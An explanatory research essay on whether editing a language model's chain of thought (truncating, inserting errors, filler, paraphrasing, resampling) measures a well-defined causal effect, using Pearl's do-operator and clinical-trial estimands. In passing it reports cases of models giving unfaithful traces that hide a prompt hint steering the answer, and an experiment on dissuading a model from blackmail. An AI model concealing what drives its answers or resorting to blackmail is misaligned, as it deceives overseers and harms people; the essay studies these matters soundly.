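# Do Textual Ablations of Chain-of-Thought Estimate a Well-Defined Causal Effect?

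## How reasoning traces are generated and edited

A *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes between receiving a question and giving its answer. On problems that take several steps, models usually answer better when they write a trace first, and the trace reads like an explanation of how the model reached its answer. Researchers usually use *textual ablation* to test whether the written steps affect the answer. They delete, replace or corrupt a step in the text, give the altered trace back to the model, and check whether the answer changes.

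Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. They estimate that 21.7% of these papers make a central claim that depends on the trace accurately describing the model's internal computation. Among the medical papers, the figure was 14 out of 35.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model takes in a string of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and puts out a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the string and feeds the longer string back in. The trace and the answer both come out of this loop. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, write the process as a product, with z for the question, x for the trace and y for the answer:

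p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) · p(y | z, x)

The last factor contains both x and z, so the answer can depend directly on the question. A model can therefore write a long derivation that has little to do with its answer.

At any point in the text, the model conditions only on the *prefix*, which is the prompt plus all the text so far. The software stores intermediate results for tokens it has already processed, but the tokens determine those results, so the same prefix always gives the same probabilities. This makes textual ablation possible. The model has no separate record of which words it drew and which words a researcher typed, so any sign of an edit has to be in the text itself.

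The model, treated as a probability distribution over the next text given a prefix, is called a *policy*. A *rollout* is one continuation sampled from a prefix through to a final answer. Sampling at *temperature* T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, which sharpens or flattens the distribution. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. A temperature of zero means always taking the most likely token. *Top-p* sampling then keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. In this example, a p of 0.95 keeps the third token at temperature 1 but discards it at temperature 0.5.

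The settings are part of the policy because the same token can appear one time in ten under one setting and never under another. Published studies use different settings. *Thought Anchors* (2025) sampled many continuations of the same trace at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, and *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) did so at temperature 0.7 with the same top-p. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) ran its main tests at temperature zero.

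### The edits

Suppose we give a model an invented problem, "A box holds 6 eggs. Mia buys 4 boxes and drops 5 eggs. How many are left?" The model writes three steps, "4 boxes hold 4 × 6 = 24 eggs. Mia drops 5 of them. 24 − 5 = 19," and answers 19. The table shows what each common edit does to this trace.

| Edit | Trace the model receives | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Truncating and forcing an answer | 4 boxes hold 4 × 6 = 24 eggs. | The researcher asks for the answer at once |
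| Inserting a mistake | 4 boxes hold 4 × 6 = 28 eggs. | The model writes the remaining steps and answers |
| Replacing text with filler | ... ... ... ... ... | The researcher asks for the answer at once |
| Paraphrasing | With 6 eggs to a box, 4 boxes contain 24. | The model writes the remaining steps and answers |
| Deleting a step, keeping the suffix | 4 boxes hold 4 × 6 = 24 eggs. 24 − 5 = 19. | The researcher asks for the answer at once |
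| Deleting a step and regenerating | 4 boxes hold 4 × 6 = 24 eggs. | The model writes on once and answers |
| Resampling | 4 boxes hold 4 × 6 = 24 eggs. | The model writes on many times; the researcher tallies the answers |

Truncation, deletion with regeneration, and resampling all give the model the same text here. They differ only in what the model is allowed to do next, which can easily determine the result. A model forced to answer after the first step may well give 24, while one allowed to keep writing will probably restore the missing step and reach 19.

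The *suffix*, the part of the original trace after the edited step, matters as much. In the deletion that keeps the suffix, the last line still contains 19, so we learn very little about the deleted step if the answer doesn't change. Some researchers also insert mistakes and keep the suffix, which makes the trace contradict itself, with 28 eggs in the first line and 24 in the last.

Edits also differ in where the new text comes from. Macar and colleagues call an edit *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and *off-policy* if it could not, as with a sentence written by a person or copied from another context. Resampled text is on-policy because the model generates it at that point, while a row of dots is almost certainly off-policy.

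### Four tests from 2023

Most of this catalogue comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, nearly all of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they sampled 100 traces at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95, appended a request for the single most likely answer, and recorded the probability the model gave each option. The traces averaged four sentences.

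Each test examined one way a trace might mislead. *Early Answering* cut the trace after each sentence in turn and forced an answer. If the model already gives its final answer at an early cut, the later sentences look *post hoc*, meaning written after the conclusion was certain. *Adding Mistakes* also tested for post hoc reasoning. A second model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. In one algebra question about how many people own at least four televisions, the error changed 24% to 20%. The model then computed 6% instead of its earlier 7.2%, and chose 4.67% because 6% was not among the options.

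For each task, a curve plots how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the trace came before the cut or the mistake. The area over this curve (AOC) summarizes the task. A value near zero means the edits rarely changed the answer.

| Benchmark | AOC, Early Answering | AOC, Adding Mistakes | Accuracy gain from the trace (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.32 |
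| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.02 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.77 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.69 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 4.38 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.71 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.28 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

How often the trace changes the answer varies widely between tasks, and this variation does not match the gains in accuracy. On LogiQA, the trace often changed the answer but almost never improved the score.

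*Filler Tokens* tested whether a trace helps only because a longer text gives the model more computation before it answers. Lanham and colleagues replaced the trace with strings of "..." up to the length of the longest trace for the question, and accuracy did not rise. On TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA it fell slightly, and they suggested in passing that such strings may be unlike anything in the model's training data. If so, a change in accuracy might come from the dots themselves.

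*Paraphrasing* used a model with no access to the question to reword the opening of the trace, then had the original model finish it. *Paraphrasing* did not reword the end of the trace because the last sentences almost always state the answer. Accuracy stayed close to the original in nearly all cases, which counts against the idea that the exact wording encodes hidden information.

They also compared models of different sizes by how often the answer differed with and without a trace. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one, so they concluded that larger models tend to produce less faithful reasoning. They did not intend any single test to be conclusive, and they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning and check their results against it.

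### From tests to scores

Later researchers turned the tests into scores. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a version of Filler Tokens that replaces the whole trace with a single "..." and marks the trace as faithful only if the answer changes. *CASE* trains models to depend more on their traces and reports its success mainly as scores on Filler Tokens and Early Answering. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) describes resampling (truncating a trace and sampling continuations) as the standard counterfactual tool and says it comes from Early Answering.

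The four scores probably do not measure the same property. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained models to improve one score at a time and checked whether the other three also improved. Another score improved in 45 of 72 comparisons on OpenBookQA and in 51 of 72 on LogiQA. The scores often improved together, but less consistently than one would expect if they measured a single property.

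The same names now also refer to different procedures. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, used all four tests to compare languages. In their versions, Early Answering keeps the first third of the trace, Adding Mistakes swaps one word for its antonym, and Paraphrasing rewrites the first three quarters. They report z − z′, log z − log z′, and whether the top answer changes, where z is the probability of the original answer given the intact trace and z′ is its probability after the edit. Their paraphrases changed the answer twice as often as their mistakes did, so they class paraphrasing as a corruption and read a changed answer as a sign that the model relies on its trace. In 2023, the paraphrasing test was a check for hidden codes, and the desired result was an unchanged answer.

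### Effects, interventions and estimands

Statisticians define a causal effect by comparing *potential outcomes*. A patient with eczema, for example, has two potential outcomes for the drug baricitinib: how much the disease would limit daily life with the drug, and how much it would without it. The drug's effect on that patient is the difference between the two, but nobody ever observes both. Comparing people who take the drug with people who do not is no substitute, because doctors may prescribe it mostly to the most severe cases.

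The computer scientist Judea Pearl's *do-operator* expresses the comparison we want. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of the outcome Y when somebody sets X to x from outside. *Causality, mediation and time* explains that this intervention removes the arrow pointing into X in a causal diagram and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. Pearl calls this surgery. Assigning the drug by lottery comes close to it, because the severity of the disease no longer influences who gets treated.

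Even when a study assigns treatment by lottery, it can still be unclear what the resulting number means. The exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate is its *estimand*. Kahan, Cro and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands*, discuss a baricitinib trial whose analysis included every patient. The analysts set aside all data from after a patient stopped the drug or took rescue treatment, and filled the gap with a statistical model. The published figure was therefore the effect if everybody kept taking the drug and nobody got rescue treatment. A reader would naturally take it for the effect of prescribing the drug in ordinary practice. Both quantities are reasonable things to want, but the article did not specify which one it reported. Kahan and colleagues cite a review in which 98% of trial reports made no attempt to describe their estimand.

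The parallel with reasoning traces is fairly close. The step corresponds to the drug and the answer to the outcome. Text that the model writes after the edit resembles rescue treatment because it comes later and may undo the effect, so experiments that freeze the suffix have a different estimand from those that regenerate it. Unlike a doctor, a researcher can run the same model from the same prefix with and without the step, as many times as needed, and so observe both potential outcomes up to sampling noise.

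In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) use do-notation to define the average treatment effect of a trace X on an answer Y as E(Y | do(X)) − E(Y). They intervene by replacing the trace with a random one. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 0.816 to 0.040 on multiplication and from 0.998 to 0.994 on addition. The formula does not specify the value X is set to, and a random trace is only one of many possible replacements. It is also an open question whether typing new text into a trace counts as surgery in Pearl's sense.

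### Affecting the answer and describing it

People often conflate causal relevance with faithfulness. A step in a reasoning trace is *causally relevant* if changing it changes the answer, whereas a trace is *faithful* if it truthfully describes how the model reached the answer.

A trace can be unfaithful even if a step in it is causally relevant, as an example from Barez and colleagues illustrates. A model finds the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm by calculating the hypotenuse, 13 cm, and adding the sides to get 30 cm. If the prompt includes a false hint that the sides add up to 32, the model might copy 32 into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning the hint. That step may well be causally relevant, in that correcting it would correct the answer, but the trace is unfaithful because it omits the hint. For Barez and colleagues, a faithful trace must be complete,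 meaning that it discloses every critical cause of the answer, and deleting steps cannot establish that.

Macar and colleagues produced the same combination experimentally, with text that influenced the model's answer without revealing what had influenced the text. They picked 40 exam questions on which the model chose a wrong option more often when the prompt included a remark that a professor favored it. For each question, they selected one trace that ended in that option without mentioning the professor. They then removed the remark, pasted different numbers of the trace's opening sentences under the question, and sampled 100 continuations at each length. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model chose the option the professor had favored.

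Conversely, deleting a step that correctly describes the computation can have no measurable effect, because the model can redo 4 × 6 without the step.

Lanham and colleagues distinguished causal dependence from faithfulness, writing that reasoning which is not post hoc may still be unfaithful. Several later definitions don't make this distinction. *LIFT* (2025) calls a trace faithful if the answer causally depends on its steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, define faithfulness as the degree to which a trace "accurately represents or contributes to" the model's reasoning, which includes both meanings. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates necessity (perturbing the trace changes the answer) from completeness (the trace captures all the information in the prompt that bears on the answer), and notes that a trace can have the first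 property without the second. A textual ablation can provide evidence about necessity, but not about completeness.

### What the number is an effect of

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the result of editing a step, even for the narrower question of whether the step affects the answer. Those who use the 2023 tests as scores take the measured change to show how much the answer depended on the original trace. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) reject that inference in *Schrödinger's CoT*. They changed a digit in one step of a three-digit addition and let the model continue. The model explicitly corrected the error in 73% of the 60 continuations they labeled by hand. They argue that an edit can change the mechanism it is meant to measure, so a step that affected the answer in the original trace can stop affecting it once edited.

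Macar and colleagues object to inserting text that the model did not write. When they inserted sentences they had written themselves to talk a model out of blackmail, the effects were close to zero, but sentences with the same meaning sampled from the model itself sometimes eliminated the behavior. Garcia found that corrupting the last third of a trace lowered a small model's accuracy by 76 points when the trace ended in an explicit answer line, but by 4 points once that line was removed, which suggests that the test had mostly located the sentence containing the answer. The dispute is over whether the effect measured by these edits comes from the reasoning in the step, an error that the model can spot, wording that the model would not have used, or the position of the answer.

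## Is a text edit a surgical intervention?

Whether an edit to a reasoning trace counts as a surgical intervention depends on what the researcher claims to have changed. The case is strong if the claim is only about the string of tokens, and probably stronger than in most clinical trials. It is weak for claims about the content of a step, such as the model working with 28 eggs instead of 24, because the same edit also changes the length and style of the text and how well it fits its surroundings.

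### What counts as surgery

Pearl describes a system with a set of equations, one for each variable. Each has the form X = F(Pa, U), where Pa stands for the direct causes of X (its *parents*) and U for everything the model leaves out. Each equation represents a separate mechanism, and Pearl assumes that we can disrupt one without disturbing the others. To set X to the value x, we replace the equation for X with X = x and use x wherever X appears in the other equations. This puts X under a new mechanism "while keeping all other mechanisms undisturbed" (Pearl, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*).

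The philosopher James Woodward sets conditions that an intervention must meet. Let I be the intervention, X the variable it changes and Y the outcome.

- M1: I is the only cause of X, so the usual causes of X lose their influence.
- M2: I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- M3: Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- M4: I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, except for those that lie between X and Y.

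A placebo effect violates M2. Suppose a drug does nothing, but patients recover because they expect it to help. The experimenter's decision to hand out the drug then causes recovery through the patients' expectation rather than through the drug. Woodward defines an intervention relative to a particular outcome, so the same manipulation can qualify as an intervention for one outcome but not for another.

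Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, state the idea in terms of probabilities. In their example, age (A) influences both who takes a treatment (T) and how healthy people end up (H):

P(T, A, H) = P(A) · P(T | A) · P(H | A, T)

A *hard* or structural intervention replaces the middle factor with a distribution that does not depend on age, such as a coin flip, and leaves the other two factors alone. Pearl calls this surgical. A *soft* or parametric intervention changes the middle factor, but treatment still depends on age. Adding $10,000 to everybody's yearly income is soft, because income still depends on education and family background. A hard intervention breaks the correlation that unmeasured common causes produce, and a soft one does not. Eberhardt and Scheines exclude *fat-handed* interventions, which move two variables together, from their theorems.

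Some common edits to a trace are hard interventions and others are soft. Substituting a row of dots is hard, because the model receives the same dots whatever the question was. Having a second model insert an error into a sentence is soft, because the new sentence depends on the old one and therefore on the question. Errors inserted into longer problems may well be subtler, and an average over many questions would then mix the effect of the kind of error with the effect of the problem's difficulty. Comparing edited and unedited runs of the same question avoids this.

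### Changing the string

A language model fits Pearl's picture unusually well, because its equations are available in full. Let h be the prefix before a step S. Let U₁ be the random numbers that the sampling program uses while the model writes S, and U₂ the random numbers it uses from there to the final answer Y. Then

S = g(h, U₁)

Y = f(h, S, U₂)

Here g and f both stand for the loop that draws one token at a time. The edit replaces the first equation with S = s and leaves f, which contains the network's weights, unchanged.

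Woodward's conditions hold too. M1 is satisfied if the researcher replaces the step with a fixed string. The model conditions only on tokens, so the edit can affect the answer only through the text (M2), and the question and the earlier text don't change (M4). A researcher who reads the question before choosing an error lets the question influence both the edit and the answer. M3 still holds if we compare runs with the same prefix, because the question is then constant and can't create a correlation between the edit and the answer.

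We can go further and show that, given the full prefix, intervening on a step is the same as observing it. Suppose the program draws fresh random numbers for every token, so that U₁ and U₂ are independent. For any step s that has a positive probability after h:

P(Y = y | S = s, h)

= P(f(h, s, U₂) = y | g(h, U₁) = s, h)

= P(f(h, s, U₂) = y | h)

= P(Y = y | do(S = s), h)

The second line substitutes the two equations. The third drops the condition g(h, U₁) = s because it gives information only about U₁, and so none about U₂. The last line applies the definition of the do-operator.

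In most systems, observing a value and setting it ourselves lead to different predictions. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one, because atmospheric pressure affects both the needle and the weather. In a language model, anything that could influence both the step and the answer is already in the prefix h, so there is no confounding at this level once h is fixed. Suppose the model writes "4 boxes hold 4 × 6 = 24 eggs" in 70 of 100 runs from the same prefix. The answers in those 70 runs come from the same distribution as the answers we would get by typing the sentence after that prefix ourselves.

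The condition of positive probability matters because, if the model never writes s after h, there are no runs to condition on and the left-hand side is undefined. The right-hand side is still defined, since the network assigns probabilities to the next token after any string, including gibberish. Spirtes and Scheines explicitly allow manipulations like this in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, where a variable can be forced to values that have zero probability in the population. So the effect of typing a given string always has a definite value, even if the model would never write that string on its own. At temperature zero, the model would never write any of the changed texts on its own, because only one continuation of each prefix has a positive probability (setting aside exact ties).

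### Where intervening and observing come apart

The equality holds for one prefix at a time, but pooling traces from different prefixes breaks it. In a hypothetical example, half the questions in a test are easy, half are hard, and the step of interest is "Let me check this."

| Questions | How often the model writes the step | Correct with the step | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 96% | 94% |
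| Hard | 80% | 40% | 30% |

Traces that contain the step end in a correct answer 51% of the time, and traces without it 81% of the time. The step looks harmful, although it helps on both kinds of question. If we insert it everywhere, accuracy is 68%, and if we prevent it everywhere, accuracy is 62%. The two calculations weight the prefixes differently:

P(Y | S = s) = Σ P(h | s) · P(Y | s, h)

P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ P(h) · P(Y | s, h)

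The first sum gives extra weight to prefixes after which the model tends to write the step, which here are the hard questions. Different openings to the same question can cause the same problem, so holding the question fixed is not enough.

The equality also requires the prefix to be complete. Some companies show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 is an open model that writes a long stretch of "thinking" and then a shorter set of visible steps. Fu and colleagues define the effect of the visible steps with the thinking held constant, and found that random visible steps lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 0.996 to 0.278. If DeepSeek had concealed the thinking, nobody outside the company could have held it constant. The thinking would then be an unseen common cause of the visible steps and the answer, just as age can affect both treatment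 and health. Editing a summary is even worse, because the model may never have conditioned on the summary.

A researcher can also get the prefix wrong in less obvious ways. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, so retyping a step may not reproduce the model's original tokens. And if a service does not let users write into the model's turn, a researcher might paste the edited trace into the user's message, which changes the apparent speaker as well as the step.

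Finally, some of the computation never appears as text. In experimental models that pass vectors of numbers forward in place of words, holding the text constant does not hold the whole state constant. In ordinary models the equality still holds, because the tokens determine all the internal activations, but the edit is harder to interpret because it sets the text without setting the computation that would normally have produced it. For example, the network may already have computed 24 while processing the egg question, and typing 28 later leaves those earlier activations unchanged.

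The philosopher John Campbell made a similar argument about people, which Eberhardt and Scheines use to motivate soft interventions. We can get somebody to believe something, but the belief will still depend on their earlier beliefs and experiences. If it didn't, we might doubt that we were still dealing with the same person.

### Changing the content

Most studies of reasoning traces are meant to support conclusions about content, such as what happens when the reasoning uses a wrong number or leaves out an option. A string determines its content, but many strings have the same content, so a researcher who wants to change the content has to choose which string will express the new content.

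Spirtes and Scheines analyze this situation with a hypothetical medical example. Researchers find that high total cholesterol is associated with heart disease and recommend lowering it. Unknown to them, total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds: LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. The table gives the risks Spirtes and Scheines assume and the population shares that follow from their other figures.

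| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of population | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

The overall risk is about 48%. Suppose we set everyone's total cholesterol to medium. A drug that does this by raising HDL and lowering LDL reduces the risk to 10%, while a drug that does it by lowering HDL and raising LDL increases the risk to 80%. Among people who have medium total cholesterol naturally, the risk is 61%. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation *ambiguous* when the value it sets leaves the underlying causes undetermined in this way. They point out that a randomized trial would not reveal the problem. The measured risk would be 10% or 80%, depending on the drug, and the data would contain no sign that another drug with the same effect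 on total cholesterol could give the opposite result.

They also describe a benign case. If the risk of heart disease at medium cholesterol is 30% for either combination, the effect is *determinate* and the choice of drug doesn't matter, though it can still matter for other diseases that depend on HDL alone. Similarly, an edit to a reasoning trace would have a determinate effect on the answer if every wording of "28 eggs" led to the same distribution of answers. This isn't guaranteed, because the network takes in tokens, and even if it holds for the answer, it may fail for other outcomes, such as the length of the remaining trace.

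Epidemiologists have argued over whether such effects are meaningful. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, objected that studies of obesity and mortality do not specify which interventions on body mass index they compare. Different ways of reaching the same index may lead to different mortality. Pearl replied in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2015), on UCLA's causality blog, that do(obesity = x) refers to a hypothetical minimal change that sets obesity and leaves everything else intact, whether or not anyone can carry it out. We can change the pressure in a tire only by changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas, but we still speak sensibly about the effect of tire pressure on how bumpy the ride is.

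Pearl's defense works for tires because the ride depends on the tire pressure, however that pressure came about. It carries over to reasoning traces only if the network contains a comparable internal quantity, one that every wording of "28 eggs" feeds into and that the answer depends on. Such quantities may exist, but that is an empirical claim about the network, and deleting or rewriting text alone cannot establish it. We know for certain that f takes a string. The two sides also disagree less than it seems, since Pearl accepts that practical interventions have side effects and that an analyst has to account for them in any estimate.

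### Content and foreignness

In *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, VanderWeele and Hernan (2011) write Y(a, k) for the outcome when treatment a is given in version k, for example when an operation is performed by surgeon 1, 2 or 3. If Y(a, k) is the same for every version, a condition called *treatment-variation irrelevance*, we can ignore the versions. Otherwise, a trial still estimates the average outcome under the mix of surgeons its patients had. That average can be exactly what a health service needs, because one excellent surgeon cannot perform all the operations.

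With edited traces, the versions differ systematically between the two groups because the model wrote the original step and somebody else wrote the altered one. A surgical trial would have the same problem if the hospital's own surgeons performed the old operation and visiting surgeons performed the new one.

Call any sign that the model did not write a text its *foreignness*. Such signs include an odd style, a gap, or a contradiction with the sentences around it. Write Y(c, f) for the average outcome when a step has content c and foreignness f, where f is 0 for text that could pass as the model's own and 1 for text that could not. With c for the original content and c′ for the altered content, the quantities are:

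Wanted: Y(c′, 0) − Y(c, 0)

Measured: Y(c′, 1) − Y(c, 0)

Measured minus wanted: Y(c′, 1) − Y(c′, 0)

The last line is the effect of foreignness on a step whose content has already changed. It can make the measured effect smaller or larger than the one we want. As an invented example, suppose the outcome is the chance that the model answers 19 to the egg question, which is 95% with the original step. If the model had written 28 itself, in its usual style, the chance might drop to 30%, so the effect we want is a fall of 65 points. If the typed error looks out of place and the model recalculates, the chance might be 80%, and we would measure a fall of only 15 points. A clumsier edit might disrupt the model's reasoning altogether and leave the chance at 5%, for a measured fall of 90 points. The explicit corrections that Kang and colleagues counted are what we would expect to see if the model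 recalculates.

If X is the content, the edit violates Woodward's condition M2, because it also affects the answer through its foreignness, just as a drug can work through the patient's expectations. The edit is also fat-handed, because it changes content and foreignness together. Clinical trials control for the placebo effect by giving the control group a dummy pill. The equivalent here would be to measure the answer under a foreign wording of the original content, Y(c, 1), but this recovers the contrast we want only if foreignness has the same effect on both contents.

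A single number for foreignness is crude, since a text can be odd in style but coherent, or the reverse. A deeper problem is that foreignness can be part of the content. A capable model almost never writes that 4 × 6 is 28, so any string that makes this claim is suspicious, however well it imitates the model's style. It is then unclear what Y(c′, 0) refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *setting* interventions, which put no restriction on what we may imagine changing, from *possibility-constrained* ones, which require at least a coherent description of the change and a way to determine what would follow. On the setting view, Y(c′, 0) makes sense for any c′. On the constrained view, the researcher must explain how the model would come to write the step. This is easy if the model makes the mistake once in a thousand runs, though the experiment would need many runs,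 but if the model never makes it, there may be no explanation.

### A driving model with a replaced trace

Whether a text edit is surgical depends on the level of the claim, as a recent experiment shows. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the carmaker Li Auto tested a model that takes in camera images, writes a reasoning trace and then issues a driving command. Using about 5,000 scenes from underground parking garages, they intervened on the trace "while keeping all other inputs and weights fixed", which is very nearly Pearl's definition of surgery.

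With its own trace, the model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 72.14%. When Lin and colleagues replaced every trace with the same mismatched one, the score fell to 11.84%. When they kept the model's own trace but randomly inverted its direction words, the score was 16.80%. They concluded that the trace controls the decision, and that the model follows the conclusion of the reasoning rather than surface patterns in the words.

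The first conclusion is convincing as a claim about strings. The text before the command largely determines the command, even when the image is available. Foreignness probably explains little of the collapse on this task. The inverted trace keeps the length and most of the vocabulary of the original, so it should look much less foreign than a trace about another scene, yet it does nearly as much damage.

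The claim about reasoning is weaker. In the example from the navigation data, the trace ends with a sentence announcing the decision, "to turn right", and the command repeats it. Inverting the direction words also inverts this sentence. If a model ignored the analysis and copied the announced decision, its performance would collapse in the same way, and Garcia's results with explicit answer lines suggest that some models do something close to this. A second task in the same experiment also suggests copying. The model had to produce coordinates for a path, and the example trace never states these, so there was little to copy. The average error rose only from 1.83 to 2.00 meters with the mismatched trace, and to 1.88 with the inverted one.

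Lin and colleagues also measure how far the log-probability of the correct decision falls when meaningless padding replaces the trace, and when a black frame replaces the image. They acknowledge that a black frame is unlike anything in normal use, but argue that the resulting bias is constant across conditions and so cannot affect the ranking. In the notation above, they assume that foreignness lowers the log-probability by the same amount for every model.

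This assumption looks doubtful for the padding, which follows the same design. One of their models had learned only from examples that reason before deciding, while another had learned from an equal mix of examples that reason first and examples that decide first. When both reasoned first, their F1 scores were almost equal, at 72.14% and 71.71%, but padding lowered them by 1.81 and 0.31 points respectively. The second model may rely less on its trace, or it may be less disrupted when padding replaces the reasoning because it has learned to decide without any. These explanations cannot be separated by this measurement.

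### The edit protocol as the treatment

A researcher who runs these tests could reply that the estimand is still well-defined. If a study specifies the questions, the model that inserts the errors, its instructions, the rule for choosing a step and the sampling settings, then that protocol is a treatment with a definite average effect. Anyone with the same models can estimate that effect as precisely as they like.

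Researchers who intervene on the internals of networks have made this explicit. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes every reported score as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. In one example, a random procedure swaps each internal variable with probability p. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 changes the claim from one about mild disturbances to one about severe ones, so the two scores are not better and worse estimates of the same quantity.

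I think the reply is correct in that a fully specified edit estimates a well-defined causal effect, but that effect is specific to the protocol. VanderWeele and Hernan concede the same about trials, where a claim that treatment is better than control always refers to the rule the study used to assign versions of treatment. The trial in the cholesterol example is sound as a trial of one drug, and it misleads only when someone describes the result as the effect of total cholesterol. Similarly, one editor's errors can change 20% of a model's answers without the answers depending on the edited step 20% of the time.

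How much this matters depends on what we want to know. If the question is whether an outsider can steer a model by editing its chain of thought, foreign text is the treatment of interest and the protocol measures the right effect. To learn what the model's own reasoning does when nobody interferes, we need a result that carries over from edited traces to natural ones. The effect of one editor's errors is like the effect of one advertising campaign in Pearl's smoking example on UCLA's causality blog. Researchers may only be able to manipulate cigarette advertising, but they still want the effect of smoking itself on cancer, because it holds across populations that respond to advertising quite differently.

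Researchers who study language models have an advantage over the cholesterol trial, which used one drug and so could not show that another would give a different result. They can easily insert several wordings of the same content, from several sources, after the same prefix. If the results agree, the wording probably doesn't matter for that outcome, and researchers can reasonably speak of the effect of the content. Macar and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their blackmail experiment and found that the source of the wording did matter.

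## What each kind of edit estimates

A step can affect the answer directly, because the model conditions on it when answering, and indirectly, by changing the sentences the model writes in between. If we change a step and let the model rewrite everything after it, we measure both routes together, which is the *total effect*. If we change the step but keep the original text after it, we measure only the *direct effect*. The two effects can differ widely even when both experiments are flawless.

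### Total and direct effects

Suppose a model is counting the ways to seat some guests. After the same prefix, it sometimes writes step s, "I'll list the cases," and sometimes step s′, "I'll use the formula I remember." The text that follows contains either the right count (m) or a wrong one (m′). The probabilities in this invented example are:

| Step | Chance that m follows | Chance that m′ follows | Correct answer after m | Correct answer after m′ |
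|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| s′ | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Let q(s, m) be the probability that the model answers correctly with s and m in its context, and let V(s) be the average of q(s, m) over the text m that the model writes after s. The notation omits the prefix because it is the same throughout.

V(s) = Σ P(m | s) · q(s, m) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895

V(s′) = Σ P(m | s′) · q(s′, m) = 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.41

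The total effect of writing s rather than s′ is 0.895 − 0.41 = 0.485.

Now let the model write its later text after s, swap s for s′, and leave the later text alone. The right count still follows nine times in ten, so the chance of a correct answer is

Σ P(m | s) · q(s′, m) = 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.83

The direct effect of choosing to list the cases is 0.895 − 0.83 = 0.065. The remaining 0.42 comes from the effect of that choice on the later text. The choice matters mainly because it leads to a correct list.

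A researcher who keeps the suffix and checks whether the answer changes would probably call this step idle, but regenerating the suffix would show that the step more than doubles the chance of a correct answer. Both measurements are right, and I expect many planning sentences to behave like this, because a plan affects the answer mostly through the text that carries it out.

The total effect can also be smaller than the direct effect. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), Pearl retells the classic example of a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill may raise the risk directly, but it also lowers the risk by preventing pregnancies, which can cause thrombosis too. Similarly, suppose the first step of the egg problem works out that there are 24 eggs, and the suffix is only "now subtract the broken ones." If we delete the first step and keep the suffix, the model has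 to answer without the number written down, and its accuracy might fall from 95% to 60%. If we delete the step and let the model continue, it will probably redo the multiplication, and accuracy might fall only to 93%. The step then has a direct effect of 35 percentage points and a total effect of 2.

### The formulas

The table gives the estimand of each common edit. In it, ∅ stands for no text, c for the cue that prompts an answer ("The answer is"), x for the question and r for a whole trace. The probability q can be that of the correct answer or of the answer the model originally gave.

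| Edit | Estimand | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a step, regenerate the rest | V(s) − V(s′) | Total effect of s compared with s′ |
| Delete a step, regenerate the rest | V(s) − Σ P(t) · V(t) | Total effect of s compared with the steps t that the model would write there |
| Replace a step, keep the suffix | q(s, m) − q(s′, m) | Direct effect of s compared with s′, given the suffix m |
| Delete a step, keep the suffix | q(s, m) − q(∅, m) | Direct effect of having the step there at all, given m |
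| Truncate after a step, force an answer | q(s, c) | How available the answer is so far |
| Swap the whole trace, keep the question | q(x, r) − q(x, r′) | Effect of the trace, given the question |
| Swap the question, keep the trace | q(x, r) − q(x′, r) | Effect of the question that bypasses the text of the trace |

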